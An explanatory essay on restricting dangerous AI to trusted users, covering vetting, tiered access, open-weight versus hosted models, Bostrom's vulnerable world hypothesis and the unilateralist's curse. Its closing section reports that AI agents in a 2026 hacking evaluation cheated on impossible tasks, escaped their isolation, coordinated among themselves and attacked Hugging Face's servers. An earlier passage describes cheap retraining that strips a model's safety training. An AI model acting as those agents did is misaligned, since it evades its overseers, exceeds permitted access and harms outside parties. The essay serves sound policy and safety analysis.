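# Can dangerous AI be reserved for people who can be trusted with it?

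## What would it mean to give a technology only to people who can be trusted?

Restricting a technology to trusted users means deciding who may have it based on who they are and what they are likely to do with it. Societies do this routinely. Airlines let only licensed pilots fly their aircraft, and pharmacists dispense many drugs only with a doctor's prescription. Now that artificial intelligence (AI) can help with dangerous work, a common proposal is to allow only people of good character to have powerful AI. Its premise is that powerful AI is safe when such people use it.

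AI is a *dual-use technology*, meaning that the same capability can be used for good or harm. A model that finds flaws in a hospital's software helps staff repair them, but it equally helps a gang that wants to hold the hospital to ransom. Banning the model would deprive the staff of that help, while releasing it to everyone would also help the gang. Giving access only to trusted users seems to avoid both problems.

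### The case for choosing the users

The argument for giving a technology only to trusted people often starts from the claim that tools are morally neutral. In *AI should be about humans harnessing machines*, the commentator Yossi Mekelberg writes, "Technology itself is neutral", and says people determine whether it does good or harm. But he is mainly thinking of inventors and regulators. Neutrality alone is also no reason to sort users, because a neutral technology can still be too dangerous for anyone to have.

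A stronger version of the argument is about skill. In a January 2026 essay quoted by Gizmodo, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described the "disturbed loner who wants to kill people but lacks the discipline or skill" and warned that AI would raise this person to the level of a virologist with a doctorate. In a passage that appears in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he added that unskilled attackers might gain the most. The reasoning is probably that, until now, anyone who wanted to kill on a large scale with biology needed years of training, and few people who go through that training want to do so. The training therefore acted as an unintended filter. A capable model removes that filter by supplying the skill without the training, and vetting the model's users would put one back. This would be worthwhile even if there were only a handful of would-be attackers,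 provided each could do enough damage.

The argument concerns *misuse*, which means harm that a user intends. Choosing well-meaning users does not directly address other harms, such as a researcher accidentally spilling a culture or an AI system deleting a database without being asked.

Shevlane (2022) argues in *Structured Access* that a software developer can't avoid sorting people by sharing only the harmless part of the technology. Selective disclosure works for facts, since a state can publish one number and keep another secret. But code and trained models are know-how, and he finds "no sweet spot" at which a user knows enough for the good applications and too little for the bad ones. His example is DialoGPT, a 2019 chatbot whose replies were often offensive. The Microsoft researchers who built it published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users who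 found substitute code online got full use of the model, and the rest couldn't use it at all.

A company that runs the model on its own machines can do better by using *safeguards*, meaning refusals, filters and monitoring that limit what an AI model will do for a user. But a filter works on the text of a request, and the hospital's security tester may type exactly what the gang types, so strict safeguards obstruct both. Several AI companies therefore now offer *tiered access*, in which a provider gives users different capabilities of one AI model according to how far it has vetted them. A vetted tester then meets fewer refusals than a stranger does.

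### What a gatekeeper can check

*Vetting* means checking a person or organisation's identity, record, purpose, competence or employer before granting access. An official can look up or ask for these things, but they are only imperfect substitutes for good character, which can't be checked in the same way. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes matching the checks to the capability of the system. Anyone, even anonymously, could use deliberately limited models for learning. Researchers and businesses would have to register and identify themselves to use more capable ones. Only vetted organisations could use the most capable systems, for vetted purposes and with every use logged.

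A gatekeeper who checks a passport learns whom to hold responsible for what happens. This has some value, because people who know their use is logged under their name have a reason to behave. That reason is weakest for an attacker who does not expect to survive the attack. Some identity checks are also triggered by the wrong behavior. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) records that one AI developer's safety framework includes *know-your-customer* screening, which banks use to establish who their clients are, for users "with high output needs". Because heavy use triggers this check, someone who needs a single dangerous answer might never face it.

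A clean record shows that nobody has yet caught the applicant doing wrong. Every first offender had one the day before.

An applicant's stated purpose is even weaker evidence, because the applicant writes it, and someone planning harm has a strong reason to claim a harmless purpose such as vaccine research. Shevlane imagines a developer that vets users to exclude anyone who wants to use a language model for medical diagnosis. Vetting would exclude the applicants who admit to that aim. To catch the others, the developer must be able to monitor how they use the model and compare that with what they said.

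Examinations and licences are best at establishing competence. Skilled users have fewer accidents, but skill does not reduce misuse, and a skilled person who means harm can do more of it.

A gatekeeper that checks an applicant's employer is relying on the employer's judgement of that person. A university laboratory has interviewed its staff and worked with them for years, so it knows them better than any AI company could from an application form. But approving the laboratory gives access to everyone there with a login, including any *insider*, a person with legitimate access who abuses it or passes it on.

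Vetting can still be useful. People who pass all five checks may well be safer on average than people who pass none, and a gatekeeper can also examine the request itself. Companies that make DNA to order should do both, and some do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) lists the screening of genetic sequences alongside the screening of customers. A dangerous sequence is dangerous whoever orders it, but with most requests to an AI model, it is harder to tell from the request alone whether it is dangerous.

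### What a provider gives up with the weights

All these checks work only if the gatekeeper still has something to withhold. With AI, that depends on where the model runs. A *hosted model* runs on its provider's computers, so the provider can refuse access, log use and withdraw access later. Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters, or weights, of an *open-weight model*, and nobody can recall them. Shevlane compares hosting to giving someone a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building they don't own.

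Suppose a virologist applies to use a hosted model. The provider checks her and assigns her an access tier before she can ask anything. Her questions then run through the provider's machines. The model may refuse to answer, as the provider trained it to, or a separate monitor may block the answer. A quota limits how much she can ask. The provider keeps a log, which it can search for unusual patterns or compare with the purpose she gave, and it can suspend her account if something looks wrong. If someone else finds a way around the refusals, the provider can fix the problem for all users at once. It can also change the rules, remove a capability that proves dangerous, or retire the whole model.

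Suppose she downloads the weights instead. The developer may make her sign terms first, and *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) counts it as an advantage that such vetting has to happen only once. But the developer can't vet her again once she has the weights. Her questions never reach the developer, so it can't log her use or close her account, and its repairs help only if she installs them. She can also give a copy to a colleague who signed nothing. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that legal terms offer little protection once weights are public, citing the alleged military use of Meta's open-weight models despite a licence that forbade it.

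She can also retrain the model. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, one of Meta's models, for less than $200 of computing, and another that needed only about a hundred examples. Those models are old now, and developers have since tried sturdier methods. According to Bengio and colleagues, removing harmful material from the training data can prevent malicious retraining ten times more effectively than defences added later, though the model may also lose some useful abilities. Such filtering also takes the capability away from everyone, including the trusted virologist, so it is an alternative to choosing users.

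The British government's AI Security Institute, in *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*, divides the defences of a hosted model into four kinds: training the model to refuse, monitoring the system around it, controlling who has access, and repairing weaknesses quickly. Once the weights are public, the institute considers the last three "largely infeasible" and the training much harder to make last. Developers who publish weights do not dispute this. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which accompanied two open-weight models, acknowledges that the company could not add protections or revoke access after release.

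As a middle course between open release and hosting, *Beyond the Binary* recommends that developers let only credentialed researchers download some powerful models. Developers can then vet who receives a model, but they lose control of it after the download. Hosted models aren't fully secure either. Some providers let customers retrain a hosted model through an online interface, and Toh and Jain report that researchers have stripped a model's protections this way, although the provider can notice and cut them off. Thieves could also steal the weights, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025.

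### Pandora's jar

In Hesiod's *Works and Days*, a Greek poem of about 700 BC, Zeus avenges the theft of fire by having the gods make a woman, Pandora, and sending her to Epimetheus. Epimetheus accepts her, although his brother Prometheus has told him never to take a gift from Zeus. Pandora opens a great jar and releases toil, sickness and other evils among people who had lived without them, leaving only Hope inside.

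Modern retellings turn the jar into a box and add a fatal curiosity, as Frampton does in *Ignoring AI warning could be the death of us all* (2026), where she likens the myth to the development of AI. People who call AI a Pandora's box generally mean that nobody can undo a release and that copies cost almost nothing. The World Economic Forum's *What Pandora's Box tells us about AI* quotes a warning from 2017 that the box, once open, "will be hard to close". The idea of an irreversible release is already in Hesiod, whose plagues go on wandering over land and sea, but the idea of cheap copying comes from software. Shevlane names both as the reasons why a developer cannot control a technology by choosing whom to tell about it, because the giver cannot take information back and the receiver can easily pass it on.

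Misplaced trust has severe consequences when a developer shares a model's weights, because the developer can't take them back and the recipient can copy them. An airline that misjudges a pilot can ground him, and he can't copy the aircraft in the meantime. If a developer misjudges one recipient, the mistake is permanent, and it extends to everyone who gets the file from that recipient or from any later one. Hosting the model avoids both problems as long as the weights stay on the host's servers.

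### How dangerous does the technology have to be?

Choosing users makes sense only for technologies within a certain range of danger. The writer Jason Crawford (2023), in *What does it mean for AI to be "safe"?*, distinguishes four levels of safety:

1. So dangerous that no one can use it safely, like the worst pathogens and weapons of war.
2. Safe only with great care, like a power plant or an airliner.
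3. Safe unless someone is reckless or malicious, like a car.
4. So safe that no one can cause serious harm with it, like anything that passengers may carry on to a plane.

Societies generally ban level-one technologies, restrict level two to trained professionals, open level three to the public, perhaps with a basic licence, and leave level four unregulated. Reserving AI for trusted people is a level-two policy. If AI belonged at level one, nobody could use it safely, which is what people who expect any superhuman AI to escape control believe. The policy would be unnecessary if AI belonged at level four, because it wouldn't matter who used it.

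The comparison with airliners does not quite fit, however. Regulators keep amateurs from flying airliners mainly because flying is hard, so they test pilots for skill. The proposal for AI is mostly meant to prevent malicious use, and Crawford puts the terrorist group and the mad scientist at level three, so the proposal applies a remedy from one level to a danger from another. Crawford acknowledges this difficulty when he says that accidents and deliberate harm may need separate scales. He also holds that safety is a property of a technology together with the laws and customs around it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the tool is neutral and only the user matters.

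AI systems also differ in how dangerous they are. Toh and Jain point out that the term "AI" covers small teaching models as well as the most capable systems, and that the worst harm each could do differs by orders of magnitude. In 2025, before publishing the larger of its two open-weight models, OpenAI retrained a copy to be as harmful as the company could make it, and judged that even this version fell short of its "High" threshold for biological, chemical and cyber danger. For models below such a threshold, it matters little whether users can be trusted.

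### Five conditions

For models above the line, the proposal works only if five things hold together:

1. Good users can be identified. The gatekeeper sees names, records, stated aims, qualifications and employers, and has to infer from them how someone will behave with a capability that the person has never had before.

2. Their good intentions suffice. Epimetheus meant no harm; he forgot a warning. A well-meaning user can still have an accident, and an AI system can still do something that the user never asked for.

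3. Access stays with them. A trusted user may lend a login, lose it to a thief or turn out to be an insider, and whoever holds a copy of the weights can hand on the whole model.

4. Others do not soon obtain the capability. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* describes how this fails: several developers restrict their models, one releases an equally capable model to everybody, and malicious users simply take that one. The strictest vetting elsewhere then protects nobody from them.

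5. The gatekeeper can be trusted too. Shevlane acknowledges that hosting concentrates power in AI developers, who earn money from the access they grant and may answer to no one for their choices. He suggests that governments or independent bodies could set the rules, and Toh and Jain would have such bodies define the tiers. Either arrangement takes the decision away from the seller, and leaves the public to judge whether a regulator deserves the same trust.

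## How much harm can a few bad users do?

No gatekeeper who admits large numbers of people will keep out every dangerous one. How much this matters depends on what one dangerous person can do. If each can at most empty a few bank accounts, a gatekeeper who stops nine in ten prevents most of the thefts. If any one of them can start a pandemic that kills billions, stopping nine in ten may achieve nothing, because anyone who gets through could still start one.

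### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

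Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines a world in which a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery would have been enough. In that world, Szilard cannot persuade his colleagues to keep quiet without telling them what he fears. If the government closes the physics departments, the expelled students will wonder why, and some will guess right. Scientists abroad will make the same discovery anyway. Nobody can remove all the glass and metal from a modern economy, so nihilists, extortionists and people who just want to see what happens destroy many cities.

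Bostrom thinks such a discovery would be fatal only under the *semi-anarchic default condition*, which has three features. States cannot watch people closely enough to stop nearly every individual or small group from breaking the law. The world has no reliable way to solve problems that need all states to cooperate. People's motives vary widely, and a few people, the *apocalyptic residual*, would act in ways that destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it.

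Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough out of its "semi-anarchic default condition", in which preventive policing and global governance are limited and people's motives vary widely. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He does not claim the hypothesis is true, only that nobody should be confident it is false.

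Some of the dangers he describes don't require bad users. States may have strong reasons to strike first, millions of people may each pollute a little, or an experiment may carry a hidden risk. Choosing who gets a technology mainly addresses what he calls a *Type-1 vulnerability*, in which mass destruction becomes easy enough for individuals or small groups to cause.

### The chance of at least one

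Suppose that each user independently has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe. The chance that none of *N* users causes one is (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual and cannot be deterred. He offers no count or survey to support this, so the figure is best read as an illustration. With one in a million as *p*, and then with half that, the formula gives:

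| Number of users | *p* = one in a million | *p* = one in two million |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| 1 million | 63% | 39% |
| 100 million | almost 100% | almost 100% |

Halving the share of destructive users reduces the risk a good deal when there are a million users, but hardly at all when there are a hundred million. When *p* is small, the risk depends almost entirely on *N* times *p*, the expected number of destructive users. Among a hundred million users that number is 100, and halving it still leaves 50 when one would be enough to cause the harm.

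To bring the chance down to about 1 per cent for an applicant pool of that size, vetting would have to exclude 9,999 of every 10,000 dangerous applicants while admitting everyone else. A gatekeeper could get the same result by admitting only 10,000 people, chosen by lottery. A small programme for trusted users therefore gets much of its safety from its size, however good its vetting is. Keeping the programme small only works if nobody outside it has the capability, because *N* has to include everyone who does.

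The assumption that users act independently is too simple. Bostrom expects the first attack with a new weapon to give other people the idea, which would raise *p* for later users. But members of one group act together and should count as a single attacker. The formula also leaves out time. If *p* is the chance that a user attacks within a given year, even the thousand-user programme faces a risk of about 1 per cent over a decade.

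### When each user can do only so much

The calculation is different if each user can do only limited damage. If *d* is the average damage per destructive user, the expected total is *N* × *p* × *d*, which falls in proportion to *p*. Suppose a hundred million people use a tool and a hundred of them each do a million dollars of damage. The total is $100 million, and vetting that stops half of them prevents $50 million of it. Vetting can therefore be worth paying for even if it is imperfect, and every improvement prevents more damage.

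In many ordinary crimes, each offender can do only limited harm. A fraudster who uses an AI model to write emails can deceive only so many people before banks and the police respond. But one person who releases a sufficiently contagious and deadly germ can do far more harm, because the victims spread it without any further effort from whoever released it.

"Easy nukes" lies somewhere between the two. One bomb destroys a city, and Bostrom thinks one person would find it very hard to build hundreds of bombs and carry them to hundreds of cities without getting caught. Civilisation would fall only because hundreds of people would each destroy at least one city, without needing to coordinate. He also describes "moderately easy nukes", where five semi-skilled people need a year to build one small, bulky device. Most cities would probably survive that. If the same five people could spend the year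 making a germ that kills billions from a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years, because a single successful attack could end it.

How good vetting needs to be depends on which kind of harm the technology allows. A screening programme that works well against fraud could be nearly worthless against engineered pandemics.

### Making people better

A society that can't keep every dangerous person away from a technology might try to have fewer dangerous people. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu (2011) argue in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* that it must. For most of history, people lived in groups small enough for everyone to know each other, and their tools affected only their immediate surroundings. Persson and Savulescu argue that human moral psychology evolved for those conditions and has not caught up with human power. Since the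 mid-twentieth century, a few states have been able to destroy the world. Persson and Savulescu expect that perhaps millions of people will be able to do so this century, through biological weapons, nanotechnology, AI or cyberterrorism. They doubt that education will be enough, and call for research into *moral bioenhancement*, the use of genetic or other biological methods to strengthen dispositions such as altruism and the sense of justice.

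One argument is that harming is easier than helping. Most drivers could kill several people on any day by steering into a crowd, but few will ever have the chance to save as many. Keeping someone alive also requires maintaining many conditions, and a killer has to remove only one of them.

In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, the philosopher John Harris (2010) finds this implausible. He points to Jasper Schuringa, a passenger who in 2009 overpowered a man trying to blow up an airliner with 290 people aboard. Persson and Savulescu reply that a rescuer can act only when someone else creates a threat, and such chances are rare. They seem to be right, at least about misuse, because an attacker can choose the time and place, while Schuringa happened to be on the plane.

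Harris's deeper objection is about freedom. He takes it from John Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God says he made man "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall." Harris argues that a person who cannot do wrong is not good, because "There is no virtue in doing what you must." He also doubts that any treatment could be precise enough. A drug that dulled racial hatred might also dull the aversion people rightly feel towards someone who tortures their family. He would rather rely on upbringing, education and better reasoning, which he credits with a large decline in racism over the past century.

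Persson and Savulescu answer that such treatment leaves people free, whether or not people can be free when their choices have causes. If they can, a treatment that leads them to do what they think right more often leaves them as free as a naturally virtuous person. If they can't, their freedom limits how well any treatment can work, and they keep that freedom. In *Moral Blindness*, Harris (2016) returned to the question of whether a treatment can be a moral enhancement if it denies people the possibility of choosing to try to be good.

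Whoever wins this argument, the second half of the dilemma is a problem for the plan. If the treatment leaves people free to do terrible things, some may still do them, and Persson and Savulescu's own case depends on the claim that in a huge population a tiny immoral minority is enough. Almost everyone would therefore have to take the treatment and respond to it. In earlier work that Harris quotes, Persson and Savulescu concluded that safe moral enhancement should be compulsory, but that biomedical treatment of this kind was possible "only to a very small extent".

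Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual might cut the Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows how many destructive people a future technology would require before it devastated civilisation, so he treats each order of magnitude as about equally likely. If the residual is one person in a million, for example, it contains about 8,000 people worldwide. The range from one person to 8,000 spans 3.9 orders of magnitude. Reducing the residual to 4,000 averts disaster only if the technology would have needed between 4,000 and 8,000 people, and that range spans 0.3 of an order of magnitude, or about 8 per cent of the total. If the technology needed fewer people than that, the remaining 4,000 would still be enough.

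Better motives could reduce the danger more where only a few actors hold the power. Bostrom observes that a nuclear standoff would be far less alarming if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. Similarly, if only specialists in certain laboratories can use a dangerous biological technique in its first years, screening applicants for those jobs more closely could make a real difference. This is probably the best case for reserving a technology for trusted people, but the advantage lasts only until the technique gets easier, and Bostrom values it mainly as time to prepare other defences.

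### Wanting to, knowing how and succeeding

The probability *p* combines at least three others: that a person wants to cause a catastrophe, that someone who wants to can make a serious attempt, and that the attempt works. Bostrom's figure of one in a million covers only the first. In the "easy nukes" scenario, the other two are close to certain by assumption, but for most real weapons they are small.

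Suppose that one AI user in a million wants to kill on a vast scale, one in a hundred of those is competent to try, and one attempt in ten succeeds. The chance that any given user causes a catastrophe is then one in a billion, and with a hundred million users the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 10 per cent. If an AI model teaches well enough to make half of the would-be attackers competent, that chance rises to more than 99 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Dario Amodei's fear, that a model could supply the skill an attacker lacks, doesn't depend on more people wanting to kill.

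Some people certainly want to do enormous harm. Bostrom names al-Qaeda and the Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo as organisations that sought nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them. Aum had money, laboratories and members with scientific training, but its attempts to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax in and around Tokyo in the early 1990s are not known to have killed anyone. The anthrax came from a strain used to vaccinate animals, which is harmless to nearly all people. It is less clear why the toxin failed.

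The group had more success with sarin, a nerve gas. In 1994 it killed eight people with sarin in the city of Matsumoto. In March 1995 members carried bags of it onto Tokyo subway trains and pierced the bags with umbrella tips, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. Many more people would probably have died if the sarin, which the group had made in a hurry, had been purer and the method of release less crude.

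Aum therefore had the will and a good deal of money, but it made and delivered its weapons poorly. Its scientists could read the literature and still failed, which may reassure people who believe practical skill is hard to learn from text, but not those who expect AI to help with this kind of troubleshooting. The case can't settle who is right, but it shows that a determined group will try again after failing, so a low chance of success per attempt offers less protection than it seems to.

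The number of people willing to do harm also depends on how severe the harm would be. Bostrom notes that hackers have crippled city services for ransom, out of political conviction or out of curiosity, but he thinks far fewer people would use or threaten to use a nuclear weapon. The number of people who misuse today's tools is therefore a poor guide to how many would misuse a much deadlier one.

### Is the world vulnerable?

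The economist Robin Hanson replied to an early version of Bostrom's paper in a blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018). He had yet to see anyone present data showing that guns, germs, computers or aircraft let ever smaller groups do ever more damage, as people often say. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone could have 2,000 years earlier. He also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had plotted an index of how lethal weapons are. The index rose ever faster until the hydrogen bomb, but the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do.

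This is a serious challenge to anyone who presents the growing power of individuals as an established fact. It is a weaker challenge to Bostrom's hypothesis, which is about technologies that nobody has invented yet. If cost and the need for large teams have held individuals back, the data will show no trend until a technology removes those limits. But without a trend, the burden of proof is still on people who think a particular technology is about to remove them.

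Hanson's second worry, borrowed from lawyers, is that extreme cases make bad law. He thinks more government might cause as many unlikely disasters as it prevents, and that it is very hard to weigh the two. He also complains that Bostrom discusses stronger government but says almost nothing about its drawbacks. Bostrom admits this and says the drawbacks are already well known.

The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, proposes two additions to Bostrom's policies. One is to map which techniques lead to which, so that researchers could find the black balls before anyone draws them. He thinks this is possible because engineers build each technology on others, which makes invention less random than drawing from an urn. He compares researchers to a mechanic, who can find the fault in a car without knowing every part. The comparison is weaker than he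 thinks, because mechanics learn from the many cars they have seen fail, and nobody has seen a black ball. A good map would also help people who want to build dangerous technologies.

His second addition is that the membership of the apocalyptic residual can change. His example is Ye Wenjie, a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, comes to despise humanity and invites aliens to invade. Ćirković proposes that totalitarian rule and ideology radicalise a significant share of the residual in real life too, so opposing them would shrink it. A novel is thin evidence for this. He also cites scholars of totalitarianism, but doesn't estimate how many people it has made want to destroy the world. He accepts that the residual might never fall to zero, but hopes to gain time.

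The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, is more sympathetic to Bostrom. The rival view, which he calls the Friendly World Hypothesis, is that technology is extremely unlikely ever to make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if the semi-anarchic condition persists. He thinks most people who work on advanced technology take this for granted. He also doubts that anyone can test Bostrom's hypothesis in the usual way, since it covers every technology people might ever invent. Evidence can only make it more or less plausible. He thinks the atomic bomb should make people cautious, because without a good deal of modern physics nobody would have guessed that two inert lumps of metal could destroy a city.

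Nielsen points out that a technology's danger depends on what surrounds it. Whether a germ causes a pandemic depends partly on people's immune systems, and fire is less of a threat where there are fire brigades and materials that don't burn easily. So the technology alone doesn't determine whether its harms are limited or unlimited. If health services could detect an outbreak within days and buildings filtered their air, a released germ might infect hundreds of people where it would now infect millions. Vetting would then be worth having even if it missed some attackers. Bostrom also wants researchers to speed up such protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones, but he warns that an adequate defence against some weapons may come much later than the weapons themselves, or never.

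### Watching everyone

Where no defence exists and a single attacker could cause mass destruction, Bostrom sees no general answer except *preventive policing*, with states intercepting almost anyone who begins preparing an attack. Some cases would also need a global authority able to make every state take part, because one lax state could let an attack through.

Bostrom illustrates this with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that upload encrypted recordings. AI software interprets the recordings as they arrive and sends anything suspicious to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or dispatch a drone or the police. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names deliberately. He calculates that if the system cost about $140 per person per year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1 per cent of global output.

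Such a system would largely remove the need to find trustworthy users, since it would watch everyone, but people would have to trust whoever ran it. Bostrom himself lists the dangers: despots could use it to crush rebellions, majorities could impose their beliefs, and people who knew they were always on record might stop saying anything unusual. A world government that fell to a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative.

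Waiting until the danger is obvious would avoid these drawbacks for now, but Bostrom fears that it would then be too late. A laboratory might publish a result one week and a blogger might explain the following week how anyone could use it to kill, while a surveillance system would take years to build. He therefore considers building the system early and leaving most of it switched off. This would still risk what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later government could turn the system on. To make abuse harder, designers could require several independent bodies to agree before anyone saw the recordings. Bostrom doesn't say whether the protection would be worth the danger.

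Ćirković thinks surveillance could make the problem worse. If it slides into totalitarianism, and totalitarianism radicalises people, each increase in surveillance would produce more people who need to be watched. The argument is only as strong as his claim about what radicalises people, but the formula does leave out the possibility that measures meant to control *p* also change it.

Nielsen also recoils from the Panopticon, but he asks whether engineers could design "provably beneficial surveillance", with strong guarantees that it would suppress catastrophic threats and leave people at least as free as they are now. He is surprised at how little harm companies such as Apple seem to have done to individuals, given that Apple knows more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about most citizens. He takes some hope from past systems having had little outside oversight,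 because this means the obvious improvements remain untried. He does not offer a design, and companies are an imperfect model for states, which can imprison people.

Bostrom also suggests smaller measures that come closer to choosing users. The authorities could bar people who show weak signs of being dangerous from getting the necessary equipment and materials, or make only those on a list of concern wear the tags. Laboratories could check the backgrounds of staff who do certain experiments. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that researchers would not need their own machines, much as users of a hosted AI model do not need its weights. Bostrom recommends starting with steps like these, but he expects them to protect against only some black balls, and perhaps only for a time.

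## Would AI be safe if every user meant well?

Suppose a gatekeeper could read minds and turned away everyone who wished to do harm. The remaining users could still disagree about whether an action was wise, or make mistakes in how they ran a model. The model could also do something other than the ordinary task they gave it.

### The most optimistic actor decides

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine scientists working on an HIV vaccine who accidentally create a form of the virus that spreads through the air. None of them wants to hurt anyone, but they disagree about whether to publish the discovery, which could help others prepare defences but could also help someone build a weapon. Most of the group think publication is too risky. One who disagrees mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the details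 are widely known.

When many well-meaning actors can each do something alone, it tends to happen even if it is harmful, because only the most optimistic of them has to go ahead. The paper calls this the *unilateralist's curse*. For example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. The landowner Thomas Austin did so in 1859, expecting a few to do little harm, and rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

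In the paper's mathematical model, each actor's estimate of an action's value equals the true value plus a random error. Suppose that publishing an AI model's weights would do more harm than good, with a true value of −1. Several developers have such a model, and each will publish if its own estimate is above zero. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a developer publishes by mistake only when its error is greater than +1, which happens 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one of *N* developers publishes is again 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, where *p* is now the probability of an honest mistake.

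| Developers able to publish | True value −1 | True value −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% |
| 5 | 58% | 11% |
| 10 | 82% | 21% |
| 20 | 97% | 37% |

None of these developers is biased. If five of them averaged their estimates, the average would be above zero only about 1 per cent of the time. But the highest estimate determines the outcome, and it tends to rise as more developers make estimates.

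Better character would not change the table, because the model already assumes that every developer means well. But if their errors of judgement were half as large, the figures in the first column would fall to those in the second. The model also assumes that these errors are independent, which is doubtful for companies that read the same research and hire from one another. Shared errors make it less likely that one developer departs from the rest, but more likely that all of them are wrong together.

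Requiring everyone's consent does not solve the problem, because one developer's mistake can then block a good action. If an action truly worth +1 needs all five developers to agree, at least one will wrongly block it 58 per cent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution.

### Deferring to the group

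They propose a *principle of conformity*, under which people in this position should become less willing to act or veto alone, to the point where the curse would be expected to disappear. They describe three ways to do this.

The actors can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone decides. Sometimes this ends the disagreement, but it takes time, and the actors may not know who the others are. If they disagree about whether to release information, sharing the evidence may itself do the damage.

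They can also allow for the curse in their own judgement. Careful bidders at auctions offer less than they think an item is worth, because the winner has probably overestimated its value. An actor tempted to go ahead alone should likewise ask what the action is worth if everyone else has considered it and decided against it. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the threshold for acting when the true values of possible actions are spread around zero as widely as the errors are. Each actor should act only if their estimate is above 0.54 when there are two actors, or above 1 when there are four. In the example of the weights, raising the threshold from 0 to 1 cuts the chance that at least one of four developers wrongly publishes from 50 to 9 per cent. A release that was truly worth +1 would still go ahead 94 per cent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues admit that people can seldom put such numbers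 on real decisions.

The third way restricts what people do but not what they think, or in the paper's words, "comply in action, defy in thought." With five developers, a rule that only the tallest person may decide would reduce the chance of a mistake from 58 per cent to 16, since only one of them could then make it. A majority vote would reduce it to about 3 per cent, because at least three developers would have to be wrong at once. Existing institutions can also restrict what people do, although national laws work poorly when the most permissive country can go ahead alone. A vote is flawed if only those able to act may take part, as in a vote among AI developers, because it excludes people who thought the project was a bad idea and so never acquired the ability.

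Deference can also stop people from doing things they ought to do. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most others with access to the papers presumably thought that leaking them was wrong, so if Ellsberg had deferred to an imagined vote among them, he would have kept quiet. Bostrom and colleagues raise this case and concede that it isn't clear whether following their principle would have improved history overall. The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* treats this concession as an admission that the historical record does not support them.

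They have several replies. People may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones. A vote that included the public might have approved Ellsberg's leak. And people in the past may have been too obedient for other reasons, so that the curse happened to push them closer to the right amount of independence. This last reply is plausible, but it makes the principle harder to use, since someone has to judge whether a field is already too cautious or too bold.

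People who defied their peers have sometimes been right, but their successes are weaker evidence for acting alone when nobody can undo the act, as with publishing the weights of a dangerous model. If such an act had destroyed civilisation, nobody would be around to record it. Still, members of a trusted-user programme who always defer to one another may keep quiet about something the public should know.

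### When the users were the developers

The curse concerns people who mistakenly decide to do something harmful. In 2026, AI companies also caused harm that none of their staff had chosen to cause. The users in these cases were the developers themselves, and no vetting scheme would have turned them away.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It launched tens of thousands of *agents*, which are copies of a model that use software tools to work through a task in many steps. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access. The agents were given exercises from a set called ExploitGym, each of which requires breaking into a program through one specified flaw. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be broken into that way, which makes those exercises impossible.

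Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat. They got around their isolation and set up a shared message board, where about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from the safety group Redwood Research. About 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. They gained control of some of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

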